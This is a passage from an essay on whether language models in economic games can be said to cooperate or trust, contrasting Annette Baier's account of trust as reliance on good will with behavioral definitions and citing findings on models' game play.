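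Downes and colleagues accept part of this. They allow that a model whose weights no longer change could in principle pursue an objective, but they distinguish this from learning through the consequences of its choices. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "cooperation" and partly about facts. They expect cooperation copied from text to break down easily when an agent meets a new kind of defection. The models that stopped cooperating when "Cooperate" was renamed "Circle" give this expectation some support. A model that kept the same policy under new names, in new languages and against unfamiliar opponents would count against it, whether or not the model had interests.

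### Trust and reliance

A similar question arises about trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. We rely on clocks, bridges and other people's habits. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbors could use his daily routine as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but not betrayed. For Baier, trust means relying on another person's good will, which makes us vulnerable if that good will is missing.

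The behavioral definition of trust doesn't include relying on someone's good will, which is central to Baier's idea of trust. A sender who passes $10 because most receivers return more than that shows trust in the behavioral sense, but she may only be relying on the receiver to behave predictably, as Kant's neighbors relied on his regular habits to tell the time. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that people demand better odds from a person than from a random draw, which comes closer to Baier's idea.

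A model's behavior is "trust-like" if the model risks a payoff on another player's choice, and risks more when it expects a better response. The term doesn't imply that the model believes the other player has good will, that it would feel betrayed, or that it cares about the payoff.

Even if a model sends less money to a person than to a random device with the same chance of paying it back, that would show only that its policy treats people and devices differently. The policy may have come from stories in which people resent betrayal. Wherever it came from, people who deal with the model would still receive less money than an equally reliable device.
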